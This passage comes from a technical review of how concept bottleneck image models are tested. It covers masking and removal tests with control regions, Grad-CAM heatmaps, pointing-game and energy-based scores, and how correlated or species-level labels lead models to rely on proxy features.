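The researchers ran a further experiment that is less open to this dilution. It used only the concepts for tail colour and tail shape, and only predictions in which the model was at least 75% confident. If the model needed the tail, masking it should have lowered its confidence to about 50%. They increased the radius of the mask from 1% to 30% of the image width and this time let it cover neighbouring parts. Larger masks changed the predictions more, but even those that badly distorted the picture did not change them much.

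Because the formulas use absolute values, they also count a rise in the score as evidence of dependence. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the regions for several concepts in a photograph of a green violetear, a kind of hummingbird, and the raw scores for several of those concepts rose. Two of the four concept predictions they show became wrong, while the species prediction stayed correct.

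The measures differ in how they treat a score that rises when the concept is removed. The model's output is still "present", so the rise lowers concept removal accuracy. It also pushes the deletion ratio above 100% and makes the difference negative. Relevant masking counts a rise of 0.1 the same as a fall of 0.1. The region has some influence on the score in either case, but a model whose score for "black bill" rises when the bill is removed is not detecting black bills. A signed change is therefore more informative than an absolute one.

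### Why a drop means little on its own

Jeon and colleagues did not delete any unrelated regions, so the difference they found between models has two possible explanations. The locality-aware model lost 21% of its score and VLG-CBM lost 10%. The locality-aware model may depend more on the right region, or it may simply be more sensitive to black rectangles anywhere in the image. Deleting a control region, such as a patch of the same size elsewhere on the bird, would help to distinguish the two. If the locality-aware model also lost 21% with the control region deleted, its larger drop would not be evidence of better grounding.

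A mask can affect the scores even if it doesn't cover the concepts. When Huang and colleagues masked the background of the CUB photographs, the concept accuracy of a standard CBM fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, although every part of the bird remained visible. The network may have been using the background as evidence, or the blank surroundings may have disturbed it in some other way. In either case, a tester who masks a bill and sees a similar drop can't attribute all of it to the missing bill.

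Saralajew and colleagues show how much a control can change the conclusion. For each concept that a bird has according to its label, they blurred the matching body part and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drops from a random mask and from an unrelated body part. Blurring the right part lowered CEM's scores by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than the random mask and 0.003 more than the unrelated part. The test left out absent concepts, so they can't explain the small drop. The same blurring changed CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so it did affect the model, but a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change.

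The patch-based model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 when the named part was hidden. They fell by only about 0.08 with the random mask, but by about 0.28, almost two-thirds as much as for the named part, when an unrelated body part was blurred. Much of the apparent dependence on the named part was therefore dependence on the bird's other parts. If the test had used only random patches as controls, it would have missed this and the model would have looked well grounded.

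*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* builds the control into the score. For each image and concept, the researchers subtract the average drop from removing control regions from the drop caused by removing the concept region. They report two summaries:

drop rate = share of image–concept pairs in which the concept drop exceeds the control drop

drop ratio = (average concept drop − average control drop) / (average absolute control drop)

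If the location of the mask made no difference, the drop rate would be about 50% and the drop ratio about 0. On CUB, CEM's scores fell more for the right region than for the control in 67.7% of cases (the drop rate), and the average extra drop was 64% of a typical control drop (a drop ratio of 0.64). These results are better than the near-zero contrasts in the other two studies of CEM on CUB. Raw scores may explain part of the gap, because they show changes that a probability close to 1 hides, but the underlying image network was also different.

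CEM's drop rate was 82.8% on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds, but only 53.8% on celebrity faces and 51.3% on PACO-LVIS, a collection of everyday objects with labelled parts. On PACO-LVIS, removing the named part lowered the score more than removing another piece of the same object only about half the time. CEM still had the second-highest mean average precision for concepts on that dataset among the thirteen concept models compared, at 86.8%.

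## Judging a concept by where its evidence lies

The pointing game uses the original photograph, so no black rectangle or blurred patch disturbs the network, and nobody has to edit photographs by hand. If a mask, box or point marks each concept's location, a computer can score thousands of photographs.

A heatmap can also suggest what a model uses instead of the concept. If a model still predicts a black bill after the bill is removed, the removal test shows that something else was enough for the prediction, but doesn't identify it. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, CEM correctly predicted a lamp's shade, but its heatmap peaked on the stem, and its heatmap for lipstick peaked on the cheek.

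Seeing where a model finds its evidence can help researchers correct the model. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but was right on only 82% of the test images. Heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, the retrained network was right on 90% of a more balanced test set.

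### From a concept score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM is the usual way to make heatmaps for concept models. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it mainly for class scores, but it works for any output that has a gradient, including the raw score of a single concept.

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer of the network, which produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the network has detected a particular pattern. Write A^k_ij for the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and s for the raw score of "black bill". The steps are:

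1. Run the photograph through the network and record s and all the feature maps.
2. For each cell of each feature map, compute the gradient ∂s/∂A^k_ij, which is the rate at which s would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂s/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results cell by cell and replace negative totals with zero: L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij).
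5. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the photograph.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At the bill, the first map has the value 4 and the second has 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. At the wing, the values are 0 and 6, so the total is −1.2, which is set to zero. The heatmap therefore shows only evidence in favour of the concept.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image. The average beak in Pascal-Part covers 0.71% of the image, so it would be about 19 pixels square and would fit inside a single cell.

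Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Guided backpropagation picks out fine details like stripes and edges, but its maps for different outputs look nearly the same. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights both animals whichever one the tester asks about. The Grad-CAM map restricts those details to the area that matters for the chosen output.

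### The rules of the game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game to compare heatmap methods, including its own, excitation backprop. This method starts with a probability of 1 at the output for a category and passes it down through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below that helped to activate it. The best version then subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which cancels the evidence the two share.

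In the pointing game, the tester picks a category that the image contains and finds the highest point of that category's heatmap. The point is a hit if it lies on any annotated object of that category. Zhang and colleagues computed the share of hits for each category and averaged the shares. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object because some of the maps were only seven cells across.

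Heidemann and colleagues kept to one heatmap method, Guided Grad-CAM, and used the game to judge how well a model had learned each concept:

pointing-game accuracy = hits / all samples

A miss can now mean that the model uses the wrong evidence or that the heatmap misrepresents the model, so they advise caution. They also needed concept masks, which CUB and GTSRB don't provide, so they ran the pointing game only on their generated 3D shapes. Later studies of photographs have used bounding boxes, CUB's body-part points, or datasets with part masks.

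The formula doesn't require the model to predict that the concept is present. In an extreme example, Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until a network assigned more than 99.99% probability to "airliner". The network gave the two animals almost no probability, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the right places. Similarly, a model could score a hit for "black bill" while predicting that the bill is absent. A tester can avoid this by counting only true positives, as concept removal accuracy does.

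The pointing game also can't score images without the concept, because they have no region to hit. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the game to such images for object categories. They made heatmaps for a network's five most likely categories and rejected a category if its heatmap's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting a category that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, compared with 60.3% for the best version of excitation backprop. A similar rule for concepts would test whether the heatmap for "black bill" stays weak on a bird with an orange bill.

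A small invented heatmap shows how the scoring works. The bird faces right, and its bill occupies the two cells in bold.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second row | 1 | 5 | **6** | **8** |
| Third row | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The highest value, 8, is on the bill, so this photograph is a hit. If seven of ten such photographs are hits, the pointing-game accuracy is 70%. If the 5 in the second row, which is on the bird's head, rose to 9, the photograph would become a miss even though the evidence on the bill had not changed. The score depends only on the location of the highest point, so a small change in a heatmap with two similar peaks can reverse the result.

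### Scores that use more of the heatmap

The energy pointing game (EPG) counts the whole heatmap. *Score-CAM* (2019), which describes another heatmap method, introduced it for objects, and Alshami and colleagues apply it to concepts:

EPG = (sum of the positive values inside the concept region) / (sum of all positive values)

In the first version of the example, the total is 40, of which 14 is on the bill, so the EPG is 35%. Raising the 5 to 9 lowers the EPG only to 32%. EPG is higher when the evidence is concentrated in the right place, and lower when the heatmap peaks there but spreads over the rest of the bird.

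Small concepts have low EPG scores partly because the heatmaps are coarse. If a Grad-CAM map had one active cell out of 49, centred on an average beak, the beak would fill only about a third of that cell, so the EPG could hardly exceed a third. The heatmap method therefore strongly affects the score. For a standard CBM on CUB, Alshami and colleagues measured an EPG of 0.28 with Grad-CAM and 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM.

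Other scores first turn the heatmap into a "hot" area. Jeon and colleagues include every pixel whose value is above half the maximum, and then compute three measures:

- Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area that the hot area and the concept's box share, divided by the area that they cover together.
- Coverage, which they call REP, is the share of the box that lies in the hot area.
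- Inclusion is the share of concepts for which the hot area contains the annotated point of the body part.

If cells at exactly half the maximum count as hot, the first version of the example has five hot cells, including both bill cells. The overlap is 2/5, or 40%, and the coverage is 100%. After the change on the head, the cutoff rises to 4.5 and only four cells are hot, so the overlap increases to 50% even though the pointing game now counts a miss. Overlap is highest when the hot area matches the box in both size and position. Coverage and inclusion don't penalize a hot area for being too large, so one that filled the whole photograph would get the maximum score on both.

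Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, limit this advantage by fixing the size of the hot area. Their concept location metric marks a set share of the pixels, such as the hottest twelfth, and checks whether the centre of the body part is among them. A heatmap can therefore score well even if its peak is somewhere else.

The Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) also uses the location of the peak but allows a large margin around it. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced the score and ProtoCBM, a model that predicts concepts by matching parts of the image to learned examples. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* adapts the score to annotated regions. The adapted version centres a 90 × 90 pixel window on the peak of the Grad-CAM map and counts a hit if the window touches the concept region. On CUB, the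 window must contain the point marking the body part. The score includes only images that visibly show the concept.

### What a guess would score

These percentages mean little unless they are compared with what a random guess would score. If the peak fell at random, the chance of a hit would equal the region's share of the image, which is less than 1% for an average beak. An even heatmap would have an EPG equal to that same share. For the concept location metric, a random guess scores the share of the image that the tester marks as hot.

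However, photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the centre of the image is a better guess. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the heatmap methods, scored only 68.1% with one network, which is worse than a method that ignores the image. On COCO, which has smaller objects and busier scenes, the centre scored 27.7% and the best method 53.8%.

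Zhang and colleagues also reported results for harder images, in which the object filled less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category was present. On PASCAL VOC, the score for always pointing at the centre fell to 42.6%, while the best method still reached 72.3%. The harder images were therefore a better test of what the heatmaps added.

The centre of a bird photograph is often on the bird, and a network can find the bird without locating its bill. A more demanding comparison would use the heatmap of another concept from the same photograph. If the "yellow belly" map peaks on the bill as often as the "black bill" map does, a hit for "black bill" is poor evidence that the model has located the bill. The second heatmap serves the same purpose as a control region in a removal test.

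The window in CTS makes it much easier to score a hit by chance. It covers 8,100 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or 16%, so on CUB a random peak would count as a hit about 16% of the time, as long as the body part is not near the edge. For a square region w pixels wide, a peak counts as a hit anywhere in a square w + 90 pixels wide. An average beak is about 19 pixels wide, so its target is 109 pixels wide. That is about 33 times the area of the beak and 24% of the image. With a 15-pixel margin like the one Zhang and colleagues used, the target would cover only 5% of the image.

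The window lets the peak miss by up to 45 pixels horizontally and vertically, a fifth of the image's width. On a bird 150 pixels long, a peak on the throat could easily count as a hit for the bill. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* acknowledges that CTS is an upper bound on the share of peaks that fall inside the region. In one of its examples, a peak on the chin counts as a hit for the lips.

### Heatmaps that cover the whole bird

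Margeloiu and colleagues were among the first to study where a CBM's evidence for a concept lies. They made heatmaps from training photographs for which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. Their main method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients of a score as a baseline image gradually changes into the photograph. The "wing pattern" heatmap, an average of separate maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, covered the whole bird, and the "leg color" heatmap missed the leg.

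The maps were just as poor for an independently trained model as for a jointly trained one. The independent model's image network never received a signal from the species predictor, so leakage from joint training can't be the only cause. For "leg color", plain gradients and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image did no better than Integrated Gradients.

These were only a handful of photographs. Averaging the three wing maps may also have spread the evidence, because a wing with a solid pattern is not striped or spotted. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing heatmap methods might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

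Aysel and colleagues measured the problem for post-hoc CBMs, using the 89 CUB concepts they could match to one of 12 body parts. They made each heatmap by multiplying the network's last feature maps by the numbers that define the concept's direction. A post-hoc CBM computes its concept score by averaging the same products over the image, so the heatmap shows exactly how much each location contributes to the score. But the features at each location may depend on a wide area of the photograph.

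For each test image, the test used the concept that contributed most to the species prediction. The centre of the matching body part was in the hottest twelfth of the concept's heatmap 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random guess. It was in the hottest quarter 33.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess, and in the hottest half 59.0% of the time, compared with 50%.

The result for the hottest half is the most surprising. If a bird fills less than half of the photograph, a heatmap that only separated the bird from the background would put nearly every body part in the hotter half, but these maps put the correct part in the cooler half 41% of the time. Some maps covered the bird, such as one for "grey leg" that spread over a nuthatch's entire body. Others highlighted the wrong part, such as one for "blue crown" that was hottest around the leg.

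The model's top concept was often absent from the image, but this doesn't explain the poor results. According to the labels, the concept was present in only 49% of the images, and it is hard to say where the evidence for a white throat should be on a bird with a black one. But Aysel and colleagues also chose the top concept by its score alone, without the species weights. This concept was present in 84% of the images, yet its body part was in the hottest twelfth only 14.9% of the time and in the hottest half 54.5% of the time.

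Jeon and colleagues computed inclusion, coverage and overlap on the 300 CUB photographs from their deletion test. The scores, in per cent, were higher than those for the post-hoc CBMs:

| Model | Inclusion | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 65.3 | 37.6 | 28.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8 | 30.6 | 22.7 |
| Locality-aware model | 72.4 | 51.2 | 29.7 |

These inclusion scores aren't directly comparable with the location scores from Aysel and colleagues, because the size of the hot area was not fixed and differed between the models. A larger hot area is more likely to contain the right point by chance. The coverage and overlap scores imply that the average hot area was 70% of the size of the concept's box for the label-free CBM, 65% for VLG-CBM and 120% for the locality-aware model, though these figures are approximate because they combine averages. The locality-aware model beat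 the label-free CBM by seven percentage points in inclusion and nearly 14 in coverage, but by only 1.4 in overlap, the one measure that penalises a hot area for being too large.

Two further tests suggest that the improvement is real. On photographs of cars, the locality-aware model's overlap was 30.4%, compared with 18.2% for the label-free CBM. The researchers also repeated the CUB test on the whole collection, using human annotations instead of GPT-4o's judgements about which concepts were present. The locality-aware model then scored 75.8% for inclusion, compared with 59.8% for the label-free CBM and 51.2% for VLG-CBM, and its advantage over the label-free CBM in overlap grew to nearly six points. On skin disease, however, the label-free CBM had a slightly higher inclusion score, at 86.6% against 84.6%.

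VLG-CBM scores low even though its labels come from an object detector that draws a box around each concept it finds. Jeon and colleagues point out that the box ties the label to a place in the image but doesn't tie the model's prediction to that place.

### Scores with the 90-pixel window

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* has the widest comparison so far. It reports CTS for twelve existing concept models and its own model, EA-CBM, on six collections of images. All the models used the same version of CLIP as their image network. The table shows scores, in per cent, for seven of the existing models. MonuMAI is a collection of photographs of historic buildings.

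| Model | CUB | PACO-LVIS | Pascal-Part | MonuMAI | FunnyBirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 56.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 85.9 |
| Joint CBM | 53.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 69.7 | 86.4 |
| CEM | 47.2 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 77.5 | 86.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 36.5 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 79.4 |
| Label-free CBM | 34.3 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 91.3 |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 61.8 | 55.6 | 62.9 |
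| VLG-CBM | 22.4 | 30.3 | 56.5 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 17.5 |

On CUB, the sequential CBM did best of the twelve existing models, but its peaks were still more than 45 pixels off, horizontally or vertically, for 44% of the concepts. VLG-CBM scored only about six points above the 16% for a random peak. The label-free CBM did better than VLG-CBM, as it had in the inclusion test. The researchers used CUB's labels for individual photographs, so species-level labels don't explain these results. EA-CBM, which was trained with region annotations, scored 98.4%.

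The high scores on CelebA are less impressive than they look, because a face fills much of each picture and regions such as the hair are large, so a 90-pixel window will often touch the right region by luck. To know how much the models add, a tester would need to compare their scores with the score for always pointing at the middle of the face. VLG-CBM's score of 17.5% is so far below the others that pointing to the wrong place may not explain all of the gap. Some of it may come from concepts the method leaves out, which count as misses.

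ProtoCBM's scores are a reason for caution when comparing CTS across papers. It had the best CTS of the models tested in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Here, after the researchers adapted it to a different image network, it ranked near the bottom on most of the collections.

The scores also depend on how they are averaged. The table gives every concept equal weight, however rare it is. When the researchers instead gave every image-concept pair equal weight, the joint CBM's score on PACO-LVIS rose from 45.1% to 61.7%, because the model located common parts much better than rare ones.

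Small regions were the hardest to locate. On the five collections other than CUB, the average hit rate for regions covering less than 1% of the image was 52.1% for the sequential CBM, 50.8% for CEM and 38.8% for ProtoCBM, compared with 83.8% for EA-CBM. A random peak would hit a compact region of this size between 16% and 25% of the time. On PACO-LVIS, ProtoCBM hit these regions 19.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The sequential CBM hit them 34.4% of the time, and its rate rose steadily with region size, to 88.0% for regions covering more than a fifth of the image. Part of this rise is automatic, because any peak is more likely to hit a larger region. For a small part such as the scroll wheel of a computer mouse, even a hit may mean only that the peak was somewhere on the mouse.

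## When accuracy is high and the other tests fail

A concept model can do well on ordinary test images and badly on a removal or pointing test, and both results can be correct. A small calculation shows how much the results can differ when two concepts nearly always appear together.

### Three faulty detectors

Suppose a test set has 1,000 computer-drawn scenes. A torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appear together in 450 of them, and another 450 have neither. Each shape appears alone in 50 scenes. Each is therefore in half of the scenes, and the correlation between their labels is 0.8.

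Three models are supposed to detect icospheres. The first reports an icosphere whenever the scene has a torus, the second whenever it has a torus or an icosphere, and the third only when it has both.

| The model reports an icosphere if the scene has | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on independent samples | Concept removal accuracy | Accuracy on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a torus | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
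| either shape | 95% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| both shapes | 95% | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The torus model is right about the 900 scenes that have both shapes or neither. Its true positives are the 450 scenes with both, and removing the icosphere changes none of its reports because the torus is still there. The either-shape model is wrong only about the 50 scenes with a torus alone. Removing the icosphere changes its report in only 50 of its 500 true positives (10%), the scenes where the icosphere was alone.

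The both-shapes model gets a perfect score for removal, although it misses every icosphere that appears without a torus. If the torus were removed instead, the model would stop reporting an icosphere in all 450 scenes with both shapes, even though the icosphere is still there, while a correct detector would still report it. The best control region for this model is therefore the correlated concept, the torus, because removing a random patch of background would not reveal the error.

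The torus model would fail the pointing game, because its heatmap should peak on the torus in the 450 scenes with both shapes. The test is less decisive for the other two models, because both shapes can contribute to their scores and the peak could fall on either.

By the formula given earlier for correlated pairs, the labels of two concepts that each appear in half of the images differ in (1 − r)/2 of them. A pure proxy like the torus model is wrong only about those images:

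accuracy of a pure proxy = 1 − (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A correlation of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy, and a correlation of 0.95 gives 97.5%. A model can therefore reach 97.5% accuracy on icospheres without responding to them.

### Training on correlated shapes

Heidemann and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this. They generated datasets of 10,000 scenes in which the correlation between torus and icosphere ranged from 0 to 1 while the other four shapes stayed uncorrelated. They trained three networks on each dataset and tested them on scenes without correlations.

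Accuracy on the torus did not drop at any correlation, while accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation passed about 0.9. At 0.9, one shape appears without the other in 5% of the scenes, or about 500 out of 10,000, which was roughly the minimum the network needed. When the researchers trained on less of the data, down to a fifth, the drop began at lower correlations, so the number of scenes with only one of the shapes matters as well as their share. The icosphere also seems to be harder to learn, which may be why the network relied on the torus.

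They then examined one case closely, with a correlation of 0.89 and half of the training data. On a test set with the same correlation, ordinary accuracy did not reveal a problem. By the formula above, even a network that detected only the torus would have an ordinary accuracy of 94.5% on this test set. The other three measures (the gap between dependent and independent samples, concept removal accuracy and pointing-game accuracy) all indicated that the network had not learned the icosphere properly.

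This is good evidence that the tests can find a fault that accuracy doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence of how well the tests work in general, because the researchers chose a case where they already knew of the fault from the uncorrelated scenes. It also can't show how often the tests would wrongly flag a sound model.

The tests agreed less well on traffic signs. Heidemann and colleagues looked at the concepts "number 1" and "number 2", which have a correlation of 0.64. Accuracy on "number 2" was lower on the independent samples, while accuracy on "number 1" was about the same on both subsets, so "number 1" seemed to be the better-learned concept. But when they erased the 1 from a sign, neither prediction changed much, and when they erased the 2, both did. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the network may use features that pairwise comparisons of concepts can't capture. The predictions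 also varied widely between training runs after the 2 was erased, which suggests that some networks relied on neither digit.

### When two concepts never separate

Heidemann and colleagues also built a dataset for each of the 15 pairs of shapes in which the two shapes always appeared together or not at all. These are some of the accuracies on uncorrelated scenes, in per cent:

| Pair | First shape | Second shape | Sum |
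|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 | 142.6 |
| Torus and cube | 100.0 | 44.0 | 144.0 |
| Torus and cone | 77.5 | 67.2 | 144.7 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5 | 72.0 | 144.5 |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4 | 66.1 | 144.5 |

In some pairs, the network learned one shape and used it for both names. In others, accuracy fell for both shapes. The researchers describe the second outcome as learning both concepts only to an extent, but there may be a simpler explanation, because the accuracies for the two shapes add up to between 142 and 147 in all 15 pairs.

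If two concepts have identical labels, training does not push the network toward different outputs for the two names, so it presumably learns a single detector. That detector's output is right for both names in scenes with both shapes or neither, and for exactly one name in scenes with only one of the shapes. The two accuracies therefore add up to 100% plus the share of scenes with both shapes or neither. That share would be 50% if the correlation were exactly zero. If each scene had two to four different shapes drawn at random from the six, it would be 44%, and this figure fits the sums almost exactly. On this account, 43.1% is about what a pure torus detector would score on icospheres. Pairs in which both accuracies fell to around 72% have a detector that responds to some mixture of the two shapes, like the either-shape and both-shapes models above.

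The damage also spread to shapes outside the pair. When cube and torus always appeared together, accuracy on the cylinder dropped to 77.2%, although the cylinder was not correlated with anything. The researchers attribute this to cubes and cylinders looking alike and normally sharing features inside the network, so a network that never learns cubes lacks some of the features used to recognize cylinders. When they checked this by training a separate network for each concept, accuracy on the cylinder rose by 21 points. Testing only the strongly correlated concepts would have missed this fault.

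Giving more weight to the scenes that separate the two concepts reduces the problem. The researchers again trained a separate network for each concept, but multiplied the error on these independent samples by up to about 20. When the icosphere's correlation with the torus was 0.88, weighting raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%. The cube, which they paired with the cone, improved by similar amounts. Neither shape reached the accuracy of a network trained without correlations, and weighting can't help at a correlation of 1, where there are no independent samples.

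### Several proxies at once

A model can also combine several proxies, each of which covers only some of the images. Raman and colleagues derive a bound on the error of such a predictor. Suppose it knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, such as "yellow belly", from those alone. It can use rules like "if the underparts are yellow, so is the belly". Suppose there are s rules, each of which applies to at least a share β of all images and is wrong in at most a share α of the images it applies to. Then, according to the theorem, some predictor achieves

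error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The proof constructs this predictor. The predictor checks the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. The term α covers the rules' mistakes. The other term covers the images to which no rule applies, all of which the proof counts as errors.

The torus model above uses two rules. It predicts an icosphere if the scene contains a torus, and no icosphere otherwise. Each rule applies to half of the scenes and is wrong in 10% of those, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.5² = 35%. The actual error is only 10%, because one of the two rules always applies. For five rules with α = 5% and β = 50%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8.1%.

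That last figure depends on an assumption that the theorem does not state. To find the share of images to which no rule applies, the proof multiplies the shares that each rule leaves uncovered. This is valid if the rules apply independently, but it can fail badly if they tend to apply to the same images. Suppose the five proxy concepts always appear together, in half of the images, and the target concept is present in half of the remaining images. The proxies can't show which of those remaining images contain the target, so any predictor that uses only the proxies is wrong about half of them. Its total error is at least 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%, more than three times the bound. The proof also assumes that each rule is as reliable on the images left over by earlier rules as it is overall.

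Bird concepts are closer to this second case, since yellow underparts, a yellow breast and a yellow belly tend to occur together. A tester using the bound should therefore measure the share of images that no proxy covers instead of calculating it from β and s. The theorem's broader point still holds, because a single strong proxy is enough to make a model accurate, as the torus shows. But the theorem concerns only whether an accurate proxy predictor exists, not whether training produces one. The 3D shapes suggest that training often doesn't when enough images separate the concepts.

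### Failure without a proxy

A model can also fail a test of location when the data contain no proxy for it to learn. Raman and colleagues drew simple images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. Each position had two concepts, "is a square" and "is a triangle". The shapes were independent, so the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy.

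The researchers then used an algorithm to alter the pixels outside each concept's own position, changing that concept's score as much as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by at least 0.4 on average in every network, and by more than 0.9 in those with seven layers. Deeper networks were more sensitive even when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or the size of the image area that each internal feature could draw on. Training the networks on adversarial edits left the average change between 0.6 and 0.9. A penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy.

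These results look more like fragility than reliance on a proxy. The edits didn't have to resemble anything in the data, and image networks are sensitive to pixel changes designed to fool them. Limiting the size of the edits reduced the effect, but some slight edits still moved a score by nearly 1. Scores changed much less when the researchers used real images from the dataset. They compared images that had the same shape at one position and different shapes elsewhere, and recorded the largest difference in the score for that position. For images with eight positions, this difference averaged about 0.06 when the training set included half of the possible combinations.

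For someone worried about tampering, this sensitivity is a fault in itself. It matters less for explaining an ordinary image, because the other shapes in it barely affect the score. An adversarial edit shows what could change a prediction, which may have little to do with the evidence that normally produces it.

### True labels with too few combinations

The species-level labels for CUB are identical for every bird of a species, and they are false for some photographs. Furby and colleagues separated these two faults using images of playing cards. Each image shows three cards, and every card labelled as present is visible, so none of these labels is false.

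They made three sets of 10,000 images. In the first, the three cards are a random draw from all 52. In the second, the cards still vary, but the six types of poker hand are equally common. The third set has class-level labels: each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, so 11 different cards appear in only six combinations. The networks reached a concept accuracy of at least 99.9% on every set. (A model that always answered "absent" would score 94% on the first two, because 49 of the 52 cards are missing from each image.)

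The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the evidence for each card. They measured the share of the positive evidence on the three cards that fell on the right one. An even spread would give 33%. For the first two sets, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%. For the fixed hands, it was low for most cards, although accuracy on that set was the highest of the three, at 99.99%. Correct labels were therefore not enough to make the model rely on the right card when some cards always appeared together.

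The four of clubs and the four of spades were exceptions, with most of their evidence on the right card. Each appears in two different hands, which helps to separate it from its neighbours, but the same is true of some cards that the network got wrong. The five of clubs also had a high share of its evidence on the right card, but the network used that same card as evidence for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts. A concept can therefore get a good location score just because the model uses the same part of the image for several concepts.

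The researchers repeated the comparison on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "support devices". When each X-ray had its own concept labels, the heatmaps for different concepts highlighted different regions. The researchers also made class-level versions of the dataset from the most common combinations of three, four and five concepts, and with these the heatmaps for all the concepts looked similar. The measurements were more mixed. On average, less than 40% of the positive evidence fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined, and the class-level models did better for some concepts, including "lung opacity". Concept accuracy was also not high, at 75% with the original labels and 58% to 64% with the class-level ones. One class-level version had only 636 X-rays, compared with more than 220,000 in the original training set, so the amount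 of data differed as well as the labels.

### The same birds with two sets of labels

Saralajew and colleagues make a cleaner comparison in their audit of CUB. They trained their patch-based model on the same photographs and the same 112 concepts, once with the species-level labels and once with the workers' labels for each photograph. Each concept score comes from a single small patch, so they could read the patch's location from the model without a separate heatmap method. They counted a hit if the distance from that location to the right body part was no more than 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

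| Training labels | Concept accuracy | Hits for head concepts | Hits for body concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 90.4% | 80% | 18% |
| One set per photograph | 74.8% | 59% | 46% |

With species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is highly distinctive of the species. The blurring test supports this. Blurring the head lowered head concept scores by 0.755 on average, but blurring another part lowered that part's concept scores by only 0.135.

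The first row looks better on accuracy alone. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because each is measured against its own labels, but readers of published results are usually in this situation, and most of those results rely on the species-level labels.

Labels for each photograph reduced the problem, but the hit rate was still only 8% for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts. In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same attribute, such as the same colour. It was closer to the right part 57% of the time with labels for each photograph and 52% of the time with species-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

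Saralajew and colleagues also estimated how accurately the species can be predicted from the concepts alone. They trained several classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. A simple classifier given the concept scores predicted by a standard CBM trained on species-level labels was right 69% of the time. The predicted scores therefore contain much more information about the species than the workers' labels do. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, since a graded score can capture visual detail that a yes or no leaves out, and the workers made mistakes. But we would also expect this result if the network recognises the bird first and derives the concepts from that.

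### Photographs with annotated parts

Pascal-Part's annotations describe each individual photograph, so species-level labels can't explain failures on it. Alshami and colleagues trained six supervised concept models on this dataset. Five reached a concept accuracy of 96% or 97%, but their EPG with Grad-CAM heatmaps was only 0.062 to 0.074.

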